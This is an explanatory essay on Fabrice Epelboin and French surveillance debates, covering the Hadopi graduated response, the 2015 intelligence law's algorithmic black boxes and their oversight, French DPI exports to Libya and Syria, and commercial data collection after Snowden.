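# Fabrice Epelboin's opposition to French surveillance laws and mass surveillance

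## Fabrice Epelboin's work and the Hadopi copyright law

Fabrice Epelboin is a French internet entrepreneur, writer and teacher who comments on how states and companies watch and control what people do online. The two French laws most relevant here are a 2009 law against illegal downloading and the 2015 intelligence law. The 2009 law is known as Hadopi, after the agency that enforced it (the Haute Autorité pour la diffusion des œuvres et la protection des droits sur internet). The 2015 law, among other things, let the security services run algorithms, known as black boxes, on telecom traffic to look for terrorists. Some critics see Hadopi as a step towards the later controls.

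Most of the biographies of Epelboin published by conferences and news sites are undated, which makes his career hard to date. Open World Forum's *Fabrice Epelboin*, a speaker's page from a Paris conference, says he began working on the internet in 1994, joined the web agency Owendo in 1999 and, at the time of the conference, edited and published the French edition of ReadWriteWeb, a technology blog. His session on private data was on 30 September, which suggests the year was 2010. Theatrum Belli's *Internet, pouvoir et libertés*, the introduction to an interview, describes him as a teacher at Sciences Po, the Paris institute of political studies, and an investigator for Reflets, a French news site whose work on surveillance exports is covered in later sections. In 2014, OuiShare Fest's *Fabrice Epelboin* described him as a former journalist who still taught at Sciences Po and had "recently"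 co-founded Yogosha, a platform through which companies pay outside hackers to find flaws in their systems. The Theatrum Belli introduction doesn't mention Yogosha, so it probably predates 2014.

Since then he has mostly reached the public through interviews. *Fabrice Epelboin*, his undated profile on the liberal-conservative news site Atlantico, lists 228 items. An interviewee does not usually write the headline or the summary, and a second expert often answers alongside, so only the answers under his own name are evidence of what he thinks.

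### Connection data, content and mass surveillance

A phone call or an email produces connection data, which records who contacted whom, when and from where, and content, which is what they said. Stalla-Bourdillon, Papadaki and Chown make the same distinction in *From porn to cybersecurity passing by copyright*, separating the "metadata" of a communication, which shows which systems are connecting to each other, from the traffic itself.

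A network operator needs only a packet's addressing information to deliver it. Deep packet inspection (DPI) equipment also reads the packet's contents as it passes, so it can pick out a particular film or a forbidden word if the user has not encrypted the traffic. But addressing information can also reveal content. For example, a list of someone's calls to a cancer clinic reveals most of what the calls were about.

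In targeted surveillance, an authority collects the communications of a person it already suspects, whereas mass surveillance involves collecting or automatically analysing everyone's data, with no prior suspicion of each person, to look for suspects. A system that touches only connection data can still be mass surveillance, and a DPI tap on a single suspect's line is intrusive but targeted.

The public debate about surveillance changed in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists many secret documents. They showed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk and obtaining users' data from the big internet companies, and that its British counterpart was tapping undersea cables.

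### How Hadopi works

Hadopi dealt with something far more modest, the sharing of films and songs over peer-to-peer networks. Users of these networks download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so each can see the others' IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections). Agents working for the rights holders join the exchange and record the addresses that are sharing a given work, which doesn't require deep packet inspection (DPI).

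*Protecting copyright from piracy*, by the Conseil d'État (France's highest administrative court), explains that the agency asks internet providers to match the reported IP addresses to their customers' identities, under rules set by a decree of 5 March 2010. According to Rees (2026), in *Hadopi : Matignon attaqué pour n'avoir pas respecté une décision de justice*, the graduated response then begins with an email, followed by a letter that the subscriber must sign for. If the downloading continues, the agency may refer the case to the public prosecutor, and the subscriber may be fined up to 1,500 euros in a police court.

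The law holds subscribers liable for failing to "secure" their internet connection, whoever used it, so the authorities don't have to prove who downloaded the files. A parent can receive a warning letter for a teenager's downloads, for example. This liability was one of the features critics disliked most.

The agents' part of Hadopi is hard to describe as mass surveillance, since they see only people who are sharing works on a watch list. But identifying those people depends on a very broad store of connection data. Providers must be able to tell which customer held which IP address on a past date, and they can do that only by keeping records on all their customers.

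### The 2009 ruling and what became of the penalty

The law's first version allowed the agency to cut off a subscriber's internet access without a judge. On 19 May 2009, opposition deputies led by Jean-Marc Ayrault referred the law to the Constitutional Council, which checks statutes against the constitution (Conseil constitutionnel, *Décision no 2009-580 DC du 10 juin 2009*). They argued that the state could make such a law effective only through generalised suspicion, by monitoring citizens and gathering their personal data. They also asked how a later government might use the same system for less worthy ends.

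In its observations to the Council, the French government (2009) rejected as factually baseless the deputies' complaint that it had kept from Parliament foreign studies casting doubt on the bill. Unlike the bill's opponents, it described the bill as a way to curb illegal downloading through "appropriate" monitoring obligations. These require subscribers to monitor their own connections, which is very different from the state monitoring citizens. The government's description has some merit, since ordinary copyright infringement already carried up to three years in prison and a fine of 300,000 euros, and a couple of warnings looks lenient by comparison. However, it does not really answer the deputies' point, because a subscriber's duty to monitor the connection has little effect unless somebody else checks for breaches.

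Bensoussan (2009), in *Les pouvoirs de sanction de l'Hadopi déclarés inconstitutionnels*, a lawyer's summary from that July, reports that the Council upheld the subscriber's general duty of oversight but struck down two other provisions. One made subscribers liable for any infringement on their line unless they could show that they had installed security software with the agency's label. The other gave the agency the power to disconnect people. *LOPPSI 2* (2010), a briefing by La Quadrature du Net, the digital-rights association that led the opposition to Hadopi, includes the key passage, in which the Council held that Parliament could not give the agency power to restrict internet access to protect copyright holders, whatever the safeguards, because the agency was not a court.

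Parliament responded in autumn 2009 with a second law that gave the decision to judges. *France launches warnings to web pirates* (2010) reports that the bill passed by 285 votes to 225 and that the first warning emails were sent on 1 October 2010.

According to Walled Culture's *Hadopi, perhaps the world's worst copyright law, is moribund*, rights holders were filing 25,000 to 50,000 allegations a day by December 2010. By the end of July 2013, the agency had sent 2 million first warnings and 200,000 second ones, and had opened 710 investigations into whether to refer someone to prosecutors. Only one disconnection order resulted, in June 2013, and nobody could carry it out because it covered web access alone, so the provider would have had to leave the customer's email, telephone and television running. The government abolished disconnection by decree the following month but kept the fine.

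Walled Culture, which is critical of the law, also repeats a calculation by the French magazine Next INpact that Hadopi had cost taxpayers 82 million euros by 2020 and brought in 87,000 euros in fines. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a system of warnings that worked perfectly would collect no fines. The real test is whether people stopped pirating, and the evidence on that is unclear. According to a December 2025 report published by the Assemblée nationale (2025), peer-to-peer downloading has fallen sharply, so the graduated response now has less effect. The report still puts the yearly loss from illicit viewing at 1.5 billion euros, or 12 per cent of the legal audiovisual market. The warnings may have driven some people off peer-to-peer networks, but streaming, legal and illegal, would have drawn many of them away anyway.

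### The law in 2026

In January 2022 the agency merged with the broadcasting regulator to form Arcom, which took over the warnings. La Quadrature du Net and three associations of non-profit internet providers and their users had already challenged the system in 2019, asking the Conseil d'État to undo the 2010 decree. In July 2021 the Conseil d'État dismissed several of their arguments, including one under the EU's general data protection regulation, and postponed its ruling on the rest. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2024, and the Conseil d'État gave its final decision on 30 April 2026.

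The Council of State found the decree contrary to EU law on two counts, which Torregano (2026) sums up in *The Council of State Overturns the « Graduated Response »*. Providers must store IP addresses separately from customers' identities, and an independent body must give its approval before Arcom matches the two for a third time. The second requirement exists because the line between connection data and content is blurred. An IP address alone reveals little, but an official who also has a name and a list of film titles might infer the subscriber's sexual orientation, as Musset (2026) reports in *Piratage : le gouvernement laisse traîner une décision de justice et est attaqué*.

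La Quadrature du Net responded to the decision with *Hadopi (2009–2026)* (2026), whose title presents Hadopi as dead, but part of the system survives. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that Arcom may still match names to works for the sole purpose of sending the first and second warnings, and may still seek identification in cases of serious counterfeiting. Until a new decree provides for independent approval, however, Arcom cannot use the ordinary procedure for referring cases to the prosecutor after a second warning. By September 2026 the prime minister had not repealed the provisions, and Rees reported that the four associations had returned to the Conseil d'État to force him to do so.

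### Did Hadopi prepare the way for wider control?

No article on Hadopi under Epelboin's own byline from 2009 to 2011 has been found, although he was publishing a technology news site at about the time the first warnings went out. It is also unclear whether he contributed to *La bataille Hadopi*, the collective book that opponents brought out in 2009. Boenisch (2010), in *Collectif d'auteurs, La bataille HADOPI*, reviews the book's 40 contributions and names five of the writers, but Epelboin is not among them.

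The book does show what the opposition as a whole was saying. In it, Benoît Sibaud, then president of the free-software association April, objected to methods that relied on surveillance of how people privately used works and what they kept on their computers. Laurent Chemla doubted that threats would make the public prefer a legal service to a better pirate one. Boenisch came away with the impression that the law symbolized a wish to control the techniques of the internet.

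Epelboin's surviving words from these years concern a related subject, the online trade in child sexual abuse images. In January 2010 he published a study of that trade between 2000 and 2010. Parliament was then debating LOPPSI 2, an internal-security bill whose article 4 would make providers block sites on a government list. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en Amicus Curiæ* (2011), a brief against that article, quotes two sentences from the study. Epelboin says there that the idea of censoring such material was only a few years old, even in the countries that pioneered it, while the people selling it had seen the threat to their income coming for ten years. His objection was that filtering would be ineffective because the criminals had had a decade to prepare for it.

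The same reasoning fits Hadopi well enough. *Hadopi law (2009–2026)*, from EDRi, the European network of digital-rights groups, argues that it was clear from the start that downloaders would just move to streaming. But that is EDRi's argument, and neither of the two quoted sentences mentions copyright or a slide towards general surveillance.

Others did claim that Hadopi led to further internet controls. The plainest version is in *Hadopi* (Bortzmeyer, 2015), a review of a former Hadopi employee's memoir, written while the intelligence bill was before Parliament. Stéphane Bortzmeyer, a network engineer, found the agency almost harmless compared with what Snowden had revealed, but counted it among the institutions that "paved the way" for ever tighter administrative control of the internet. This is only a remark, and he does not explain how Hadopi contributed.

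One possible route is through filtering. In 2008 Jérôme Roger, who spoke for France's independent record producers, suggested that any filters deployed against child abuse images should prompt some thought about copyright too. In January 2010 President Nicolas Sarkozy told the culture sector that filtering trials against piracy should start without delay. La Quadrature du Net cited both statements when it warned that article 4 would set a precedent. Horten (2010), in *French LOPPSI law threatens net filtering*, found that many commentators expected the same. The worry was reasonable, given that the president had openly called for filtering against piracy. It reverses the order in Bortzmeyer's, though, because filtering would start with child protection and then extend to copyright.

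A ministerial answer in the records of the Assemblée nationale states that Hadopi could only evaluate filtering experiments run by others, and that no trial of deep packet inspection (DPI) had yet taken place. This weakens any claim that the copyright agency built the technology that the intelligence services later used.

Tréguer offers a rival explanation in *Pouvoir et résistance dans l'espace public*, a thesis on the history of free expression and state control. He ties the internet controls of 2001 to 2017 to the "war on terror". The dates support him on at least one point, because the retention of the connection data Hadopi depends on began with a French security law of November 2001. That law came two months after the attacks in the United States and almost nine years before anyone received a copyright warning about a film.

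The claim that Hadopi prepared the way for the intelligence law is strongest when it concerns Hadopi's effect on the law, but even there the evidence is mixed. The 2009 ruling gave opponents of internet controls a strong precedent, which La Quadrature du Net used against article 4 without success, as the Constitutional Council let the article stand in March 2011. In the 2024 judgment, which concerned film and music piracy, the EU's top court held that keeping everyone's IP addresses is not always a serious intrusion on fundamental rights. La Quadrature du Net, in remarks quoted by Walled Culture, admitted that it had lost on the principle, since the court had loosened its own earlier case law and accepted that some access to such data needs no independent review beforehand. A dispute about downloads therefore widened what European states may do with connection data, but this happened nine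 years after the intelligence law, so it is poor evidence that Hadopi prepared the way for that law in particular.

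## The 2015 intelligence law and its algorithmic black boxes

The French cabinet approved the intelligence bill on 19 March 2015, ten weeks after gunmen killed 17 people in and around Paris, most of them in an attack on the satirical weekly Charlie Hebdo. The government chose an accelerated procedure, and Parliament passed the final text on 24 June, according to the Constitutional Council's *Commentaire, Décisions nos 2015-713 DC et 2015-714 DC* (2015). President François Hollande then referred the law to the Council. He was the first president to do so, according to Global Voices Advox's *Facing Sweeping Surveillance Bill, French Public Falls Between Alarm and Indifference* (2015).

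Much of the law gave a legal basis to what the intelligence services were already doing, as ConstitutionNet's *France under mass-surveillance?* explains. The black boxes caused the most controversy.

### How a black box works

To set up a black box, an intelligence service applies to the prime minister and describes the pattern it wants the program to look for in connection data. The CNCTR, a nine-member commission of parliamentarians, senior judges and one technical expert, gives an opinion before the prime minister decides. The first authorisation lasts two months. To renew it, the service must report how many identifiers the program flagged and how relevant they were.

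The program goes through the connection data of everyone on the network. According to ConstitutionNet, it may look at such things as how often and when people use a given site, which keywords they use and whom they contact. As a hypothetical example, the members of a known cell might all open the same obscure forum within minutes of a new message and then switch to the same encrypted service. The program could look for other people's connections that follow that sequence. It may keep only the matching data and must not reveal whose they are.

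To identify the person behind an alert, the service needs a second authorisation from the prime minister, after another CNCTR opinion. It must then destroy the data within 60 days unless they confirm a threat. Listening to the person's calls requires a further authorisation. *French surveillance law permits data mining, drawing criticism from privacy advocates*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the government relied on this separation between detection and identification when it first presented the idea, arguing that the data were anonymous at the first stage and so posed no threat to privacy.

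The data are better described as pseudonymous than anonymous, because the names are only withheld until someone requests them. The operator can still link the data to a customer, and the purpose of the second authorisation is to make that link.

### The arguments of 2015

Epelboin does not discuss the law in any known article or interview from 2015. The arguments against it that follow come from others, mainly La Quadrature du Net.

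La Quadrature du Net's *Patching the French Intelligence Bill* objects that the government presented the French system as the opposite of the American and British ones Snowden had exposed, while copying their methods. It cites the black boxes and the bill's provisions on "international surveillance". *Avis sur le projet de loi relatif au renseignement* (2015) criticises how quickly the bill was moving. The national human rights commission (CNCDH) adopted it unanimously on 16 April, four weeks after the cabinet meeting. *Projet de saisine du Conseil constitutionnel par les parlementaires français* (2015), a draft of the deputies' referral to the Constitutional Council, complains that the impact study contained little or nothing on the algorithms, the least familiar technique in the bill.

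When Prime Minister Manuel Valls presented the bill to deputies on 13 April, he denied that it created an apparatus of mass surveillance, as Revue Politique et Parlementaire records. According to La Quadrature du Net, he even said the text would forbid it. In his committee's report, *Rapport sur le projet de loi relatif au renseignement* (2015), Jean-Jacques Urvoas, the deputy who steered the bill through the Assemblée nationale, also denied that it allowed indiscriminate mass surveillance.

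The government could point to real limits on the black boxes. In 2015 the services could use them only against terrorism, the programs could not read the content of messages, and nobody could learn a suspect's name without a new decision. According to Associated Press' *After years in shadows, France wants legal data monitoring* (2015), officials also told reporters that Facebook and Google already kept and analysed far more information about their customers than the government wanted to. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because people can leave Facebook, even if they lose something by it, but can't opt out of a black box on their operator's network. Facebook also can't send police to search their homes.

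### Is analysing everyone's data already mass surveillance?

A black box counts as mass surveillance if the term is defined broadly. The government in effect used a narrower definition, in which surveillance starts when an official learns something about an identifiable person. The underlying disagreement is therefore about whether people are harmed when a program reads their data but no human ever sees the result.

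The government's view has some merit. Few people feel watched by a spam filter, even though it scans every message, and someone whose data pass through a black box without setting off an alert will never know and will suffer no direct consequence. But unlike a spam filter, which is run for the user's benefit, a black box checks people for signs of guilt. People who know about the check may also avoid websites or contacts that could look suspicious, and the state can change what it is looking for without telling them.

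In *The French Intelligence Act*, a legal comparison with American law, Mastor rejects both the nickname "French Patriot Act" and the claim that France was authorising mass surveillance just as the United States was about to prohibit it. The American programme stored the whole country's phone records for later querying, whereas a black box filters traffic and retains only the matches. Tréguer, a founding member of La Quadrature du Net, reaches the opposite conclusion in a paper on the reform, finding it paradoxical that the protests after Snowden ended in clear French rules authorising large-scale surveillance. Their positions are closer than they sound, because a system can be more restrained than the American one and still examine everybody.

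The Conseil national du numérique (2015), which advises the government on digital policy, took an intermediate position. It welcomed the new oversight commission but regretted that the bill did not limit intrusive methods to cases where nothing else would work. Its vice-president, Godefroy Beauvallet, wanted the bill to include a binding ban on mass surveillance, because he thought it was not enough to keep repeating that this was no French Patriot Act. If the government meant its denial, it could easily have accepted such a ban, unless the black boxes themselves would have breached it.

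The Constitutional Council allowed the black boxes in its *Décision n° 2015-713 DC* of 23 July 2015. As La Quadrature du Net (2021) notes in a submission to the Council on a later bill, one condition was that the data analysed could never concern the content of messages or of the information people consult. The association adds that the Council accepted techniques that do reach content only because they were targeted. ConstitutionNet's mention of keywords shows how hard this limit is to maintain, because what someone types into a search engine is content in any ordinary sense.

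The EU's Court of Justice addressed the question more directly on 6 October 2020, in a case that La Quadrature du Net and others had begun in the French courts. It agreed with the critics that automated analysis of all users' traffic and location data seriously interferes with their rights, even before anyone identifies a suspect. But it allowed a state to use such analysis while it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, provided that the criteria are reliable, a human re-examines each alert before anyone acts on it, and a court or independent body can review the measure with binding effect.

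### Can an algorithm find rare threats?

A few months after the law passed, *Les services de renseignement à la porte du Big Data* (Vidal, 2015) focused on whether black boxes could work rather than on the general objections. Vidal concluded that false positives, innocent people whom the program flags, would make the procedure useless.

Terrorists are so rare that even a very accurate program would produce mostly false alerts. In an invented example, a network has 50 million users, of whom 5,000 are real threats. A program that detects 99 per cent of the threats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other users would produce 4,950 correct alerts and 499,950 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be correct.

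In general, if *p* is the share of users who are real threats, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are correct is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Here *p* is one in 10,000. For even half the alerts to be right, *f* would also have to be about one in 10,000, a hundred times lower than in the example. And 5,000 is a high estimate of the number of threats. With 50, the same program would give about 50 correct alerts and 500,000 false ones.

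Defenders of the technique can reply that a service would use a less crude program. It could look for a narrow sequence of actions that hardly any innocent person would perform. If this program caught half of the 5,000 threats and wrongly flagged one innocent user in 100,000, it would produce 2,500 correct alerts and about 500 false ones, so five alerts in six would be right. It would miss the other 2,500 threats, but a service with no better leads might gladly accept that.

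Human review also helps, but only to a limited extent. At ten minutes an alert, checking all 504,900 alerts in the first example would take about 84,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 50 people. A large service could have enough staff for that, but the analysts would see only connection data without names. They would often have to identify a person to tell whether they were a jihadist or a journalist who reads the same forum. Each identification needs the prime minister's authorisation, and no prime minister could give half a million requests serious consideration.

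Vidal's arithmetic is a good argument against a broad search for "suspicious behaviour", but a much weaker one against a narrow search for people who behave like a known network. The narrow search is possible only if terrorists share habits that other people don't have. Members of an organised group may well share such habits, since they have to communicate. A lone attacker who talks to nobody leaves far less to find, and there have been too few such attackers to build a reliable profile from their past behaviour.

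There is little public evidence on how well the black boxes work. The services didn't put the first one into use until late 2017, more than two years after the law passed, which suggests that useful criteria were hard to write. *Techniques de renseignement* (Intelligence Online, June 2026) reported that six algorithms were in service and that the government had sent a report on their use against terrorism to the chairs of the law and defence committees in both chambers. That small number fits the account of narrow, specific programs better than that of a general dragnet. To judge whether the algorithms work, outsiders would need to know what share of the alerts led to a real threat, and how many of those threats the services would have found anyway.

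While the bill was new, Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, made a related complaint to the Associated Press. She said the Parliament had called in 2011 for an evaluation of counter-terrorism tools, and that the agencies had never since been able to show the benefits of collecting data. Secrecy explains some of this, because an agency that described its successes would teach its targets what to avoid. But it also means the public has to trust claims about the technique's value from the people who want to use it.

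### The CNCTR and the Conseil d'État as checks

The 2015 law allowed surveillance to begin without any judge's involvement. The CNCTR gave its opinion, but the prime minister could ignore it. In their draft referral, the deputies objected to this concentration of power in the executive and to the lack of any recourse to the ordinary courts, which the French constitution makes the guardians of individual liberty.

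People who think that an intelligence service is watching them can complain to the CNCTR and then to the Conseil d'État, where judges with security clearance examine the secret file. Revue Politique et Parlementaire lists what the court can do if it finds a breach: cancel the authorisation, compensate the person, order the destruction of the data and alert the public prosecutor. These are strong powers, but a complainant needs a reason to complain, and the services do not tell people that they have been under surveillance. A complainant who loses learns only that the court found nothing illegal, and can't tell whether there was any surveillance. The CNCTR can also bring a case itself, which matters more in practice because it sees the surveillance requests.

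In July 2015, the Constitutional Council struck down two of the law's weakest provisions. One was an emergency procedure that would have let agents act without the prime minister's authorisation or a CNCTR opinion. The other was the article on international surveillance, which the Council rejected because Parliament had left the rules on using, keeping and deleting the data to a government decree. According to Global Voices Advox, members of Parliament supplied the missing rules that September in a bill of their own, which, unlike a government bill, needed no impact study. Parliament passed it in November.

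The lack of a binding opinion took longer to fix. After the EU ruling of 2020, the Conseil d'État held in April 2021 that the CNCTR's prior control was insufficient for this reason. At a hearing that spring, the Assemblée nationale's defence committee heard that no prime minister had ever overridden an unfavourable opinion. That record is reassuring, but it depended on each prime minister's restraint. Under a law of July 2021, if the prime minister overrides the CNCTR, the commission must refer the matter to the Conseil d'État, which has 24 hours to rule. Surveillance cannot begin until it rules, except in justified emergencies.

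On paper, the checks are now much better than those the critics attacked in 2015. Doubts remain about how well the CNCTR's nine members can judge a program's criteria, and whether anyone outside can judge their work. Vincent Mazauric, who became the CNCTR's president in March 2025, appeared before the Assemblée nationale's law committee that year behind closed doors, at his own request, so that he could speak freely. A frank private hearing may well be more useful to deputies than a guarded public one, but it leaves citizens no better informed.

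### How the scope has grown

The black boxes began as an experiment due to end in 2018. Parliament added to the 2015 framework with laws in 2017 and 2021, according to the Délégation parlementaire au renseignement's *La politique publique du renseignement est-elle bien contrôlée ?* (2023). The 2017 law extended the experiment, and the 2021 law made the black boxes permanent.

The 2021 law also let the algorithms analyse full web addresses. A domain name shows only that somebody visited a health site, for example, while the full address may show that they read its page on HIV. La Quadrature du Net argued in its submission that this broke the Constitutional Council's rule against analysing the information people consult. The association had a good case in principle, but most websites now encrypt their traffic, so an operator usually sees only the domain.

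In July 2024 a law against foreign interference extended the use of the algorithms beyond terrorism on a trial basis. In 2025 Parliament voted to extend it to organised crime in a law against drug trafficking. The Constitutional Council reviewed that law in June 2025 and refused to let the algorithms analyse full web addresses. It had first ruled out the analysis of content in 2015.

These extensions support the critics' prediction that a tool justified by terrorism would be used for other purposes. The extension to organised crime is the hardest to reconcile with the 2020 EU ruling, which allowed the analysis of everyone's data only in the face of a serious threat to national security. Drug trafficking is a serious crime, but the court has treated serious crime as a lesser justification. Traffickers outnumber terrorists, so a larger share of alerts should be correct, but each correct alert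 prevents a smaller harm than a bombing.

### Police use of AI in 2026

By autumn 2026 the argument had extended beyond the intelligence services to the ordinary police. On 21 October, *Contre les violences urbaines, la police française expérimente une IA* (Blanvillain, 2026) reported that the French police were testing AI to predict crowd movements and prevent riots, following several other countries. Two days later Atlantico published an interview with Epelboin and the internet engineer Pierre Beyssac on predictive policing and algorithmic video surveillance, in which software searches camera footage for events such as a crowd forming.

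In the introduction to *Maintien de l'ordre et/ou contrôle social* (2026), Atlantico's editors ask whether preventing disorder might end with the whole of society under surveillance. In the summary, they ask who besides offenders might become a target. Epelboin's answers can't be inferred from these questions.

Forecasting riots raises questions close to those about black boxes, but the answers may differ. Riots are far more common than terrorist attacks, so there is more data to learn from. A forecast about a district also puts no particular person under suspicion, and if it is wrong, the police have only sent officers to a quiet street. But a program can't easily distinguish a crowd that will riot from one that will only march, and a heavy police presence may put people off a lawful protest. Predictions can also reinforce themselves, because officers record more offences wherever they are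 sent, and the program then rates those places as more dangerous. The CNCTR offers no protection here, since it supervises the intelligence services' techniques, not the ordinary police's cameras and forecasts.

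## Surveillance exports, commercial data collection and democracy after Snowden

In 2007 the French technology company Amesys signed a contract to supply Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya with a system for monitoring the internet. The computer maker Bull bought Amesys in 2010, and the Libyan uprising a year later made the contract a scandal.

The system, Eagle, relied on deep packet inspection (DPI). Probes on the network's main links copied the traffic, and software reassembled it into emails, chats, web searches and internet calls, then stored them in a database. An analyst could enter a name, an email address or a keyword, read the matching messages and see a chart of the person's contacts. Since the messages were already stored, the analyst could also read what people had written before anyone suspected them. Eagle was therefore far more intrusive than a French black box.

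Reflets took up the subject in February 2011, the month the uprising began. Champagne, one of its journalists, explains in *Reflets.info, french leading hack-journalism media, receives death threats* that the site wanted to publicize sales of DPI equipment to dictatorships, which used it to identify and track their opponents. He calls France's position "extremely awkward" because it was posing as Libya's liberator a few months after helping Gaddafi hunt the opposition. He also reports that two unconnected sources had overheard threats to kill the Reflets team and members of the hacker group Telecomix if the investigation continued.

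In August 2011, after Tripoli fell, Wall Street Journal reporters entered an abandoned internet monitoring centre in the city. They found Amesys training manuals and files of emails and chats that Gaddafi's agents had intercepted. Until then, Amesys could have argued that nobody knew how Libya used the equipment.

Amesys said in a statement at the start of September that it had delivered only analysis equipment, which covered a few thousand internet connections and could not read encrypted calls or monitor telephone lines. It also said that it had obeyed French and international law, and that Libya was then fighting al-Qaeda and repairing its relations with the West. But that month Le Figaro published a French military man's account of helping to put the whole country under interception.

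The diplomatic part of Amesys's defence is accurate, since President Sarkozy received Gaddafi in Paris in December 2007. But to show that relations had improved, Amesys cited Libya's release that year of a group of Bulgarian nurses, who had said that Libyan police tortured them into confessing. Anyone following that case had reason to ask what the same police would do with a database of private messages. The small number of connections is also a weak defence, because agents who can choose whose lines to monitor don't need many.

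### Qosmos, the courts and the export rules

Champagne writes in *Network surveillance* that Bloomberg revealed in November 2011 that a second French company, Qosmos, was supplying DPI probes for a monitoring system in Bashar al-Assad's Syria. Qosmos was less directly involved with the government, as a subcontractor of the German company Utimaco, which was itself a subcontractor of the Italian company Area SpA. When Bloomberg reported this, the Syrian uprising was nine months old and about 3,000 people had died. Qosmos announced it was pulling out, and has maintained that its equipment never became operational in Syria.

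Two human-rights organisations, the International Federation for Human Rights and France's Human Rights League, filed complaints against both companies. Judges in Paris then investigated each case as possible complicity in torture. In 2021 they charged Amesys and several executives over Libya, and in November 2022 the Paris appeal court upheld the charges against the company. A charge at this stage means the judges see serious evidence, but the case can still end without a trial. The status of both cases in 2026 is unclear.

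To prove complicity, the prosecution has to connect the equipment to particular acts of torture and show that the seller knowingly helped. The files from Tripoli make the connection plausible in the Libyan case, especially if former prisoners can testify that interrogators showed them their own emails. If Qosmos is right that its probes never worked in Syria, they can't have led the police to anyone.

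The scandals also led to a change in export rules. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 states on which weapons and "dual-use" goods (products with both civilian and military uses) should need an export licence. In December 2013 its members added internet surveillance systems to the list. The entry covers only systems that work on a large operator's network, analyse the content of traffic, extract and index it, and are designed both to search for particular people and to map their contacts. Eagle fits this definition closely, but a multi-purpose probe might not, because many companies use similar equipment to manage their networks. The entry also exempts systems designed for marketing.

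The EU added the new entry to its own rules at the end of 2014. Since 2021 it has also let governments require a licence for unlisted surveillance products that might be used for repression. This closes part of the gap for probes, but each government decides how strictly to grant licences. The French government was courting Gaddafi in 2007 and might well have approved the Amesys contract.

### Were the exported systems used in France?

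If a company has built a system that can search a whole country's emails, its own government might want one too. Champagne signed both Reflets articles described above, and it is unclear which articles Epelboin signed. It is therefore not possible to say what Epelboin concluded from the exports, or whether he argued that France would use the same systems at home.

Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist who specialises in surveillance, came close to that argument in October 2011, when he reported on the news site OWNI that the French state was also a customer of Amesys. This does not show that the state installed Eagle on the national network, since a defence company normally sells equipment to its own government.

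In July 2013 Le Monde reported that France's foreign intelligence service was collecting connection data from phones and computers in bulk, including from people in France. If so, the state was already carrying out surveillance at home similar to what French companies had sold abroad. But it had its own engineers and programme, and the report could be true whether or not Libya had tested the technology first.

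The 2015 intelligence law is mixed evidence. Someone worried about the exports might have predicted the black boxes, but not that the law would bar them from reading content, which was Eagle's main purpose. The evidence supports a modest version of the claim, that French companies and agencies had similar skills and that the state wanted to use them on its own networks, but it doesn't show that a system sold to a dictator was later used in France.

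### Google and surveillance capitalism

Amesys needed a government as its customer. Google and Facebook collect more than Eagle ever did, and they do it to sell advertising.

Shoshana Zuboff, an American social scientist, calls this business model surveillance capitalism. In her account, a company records what people do while they use its service. It needs some of these records to run the service, such as the words someone types into a search engine. It uses the rest, such as how long the person lingered over each result, to predict what the person will do next. It then sells advertisers the chance to act on the prediction. The more a company records, the better its predictions should be, so it has a reason to collect data from people's cars, homes and phones as well.

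The writer Cory Doctorow accepts that the data collection is harmful but thinks Zuboff takes the companies' boasts about prediction too seriously. In his view, their power comes mainly from monopoly, because a company doesn't need to predict what people will do if they have nowhere else to go.

Doctorow's version fits the subject of Epelboin's article *Faut-il nous dégoogliser d’urgence ?* ("Do we urgently need to de-Google ourselves?"), which Atlantico published on 9 June 2026. The article is about reCAPTCHA, the Google test that websites use to tell people from automated programs. According to Atlantico's introduction, Google is turning the test into a system for certifying identity, which would make the company a compulsory intermediary between people and the web. The introduction, which Atlantico's editors may have written, doesn't mention the state, so it doesn't show how Epelboin relates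 companies' data to government power.

According to the EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group), Google is experimenting with "reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification", which will let companies block people whose phones run independent versions of Android. Many of them chose these versions to avoid Google's trackers and advertisements. A bank or a ticket seller could now shut them out, although they have done nothing wrong.

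Websites need defences against automated programs, which can now pass most of the old puzzles. Checking a phone's software doesn't necessarily reveal its owner to a website, so "certifying identity" may overstate what Google is doing. But the worry about dependence is a good one, because people can refuse Google's profiling only if they can live reasonably well without Google, and a test like this makes that harder.

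This is relevant to the objection that people who accept Google's profiling have little basis for rejecting a state program that uses far less revealing data. French officials made a similar comparison in 2015.

The usual reply is that a state, unlike a company, can arrest and punish people. If Google wrongly guesses that someone wants a new car, the person sees car advertisements. If a black box wrongly links the same person to a terrorist cell, intelligence officers may learn their name and ask for permission to listen to their calls. People can reasonably accept crude guesses for advertising but refuse them for surveillance.

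The state is also easier to control than Google, because the CNCTR and the courts can check the intelligence services and voters can replace the government. This is a good argument for regulating Google more strictly, but a weaker defence of the black boxes, since the state can do more harm and therefore needs stronger controls.

Another problem with the objection is that state and commercial collection often overlap. Snowden's documents had already shown this, and the American government acknowledged in a report declassified in 2023 that its intelligence agencies were buying large amounts of personal data on the open market. Critics of state surveillance who ignore commercial collection therefore leave out one of the state's best sources of data. Someone who lets a company track their movements may also be giving that record to a government without having agreed to it.

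### What Snowden's disclosures mean for democracy

Theatrum Belli describes Epelboin as a specialist in information warfare and in how surveillance technologies affect governance around the world. His own statements about Snowden are hard to trace, so the argument that the disclosures revealed a threat to democracy has to come from others.

Part of that case is about consent, because citizens can't vote for or against a programme they have never heard of. Before June 2013, few members of the US Congress understood how extensive the collection of phone records was. The state has to keep particular targets secret, but hiding whether it collects everyone's records is much harder to defend, since terrorists already assume that somebody may be listening.

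Surveillance may also change what people dare to read. In a 2016 study, the Canadian legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped sharply after the disclosures of June 2013. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so if fear caused the drop, the surveillance was deterring innocent people. The study is better evidence than most of what either side offers, but it can't show what each reader was thinking, and a drop in visits to Wikipedia doesn't show that political activity fell.

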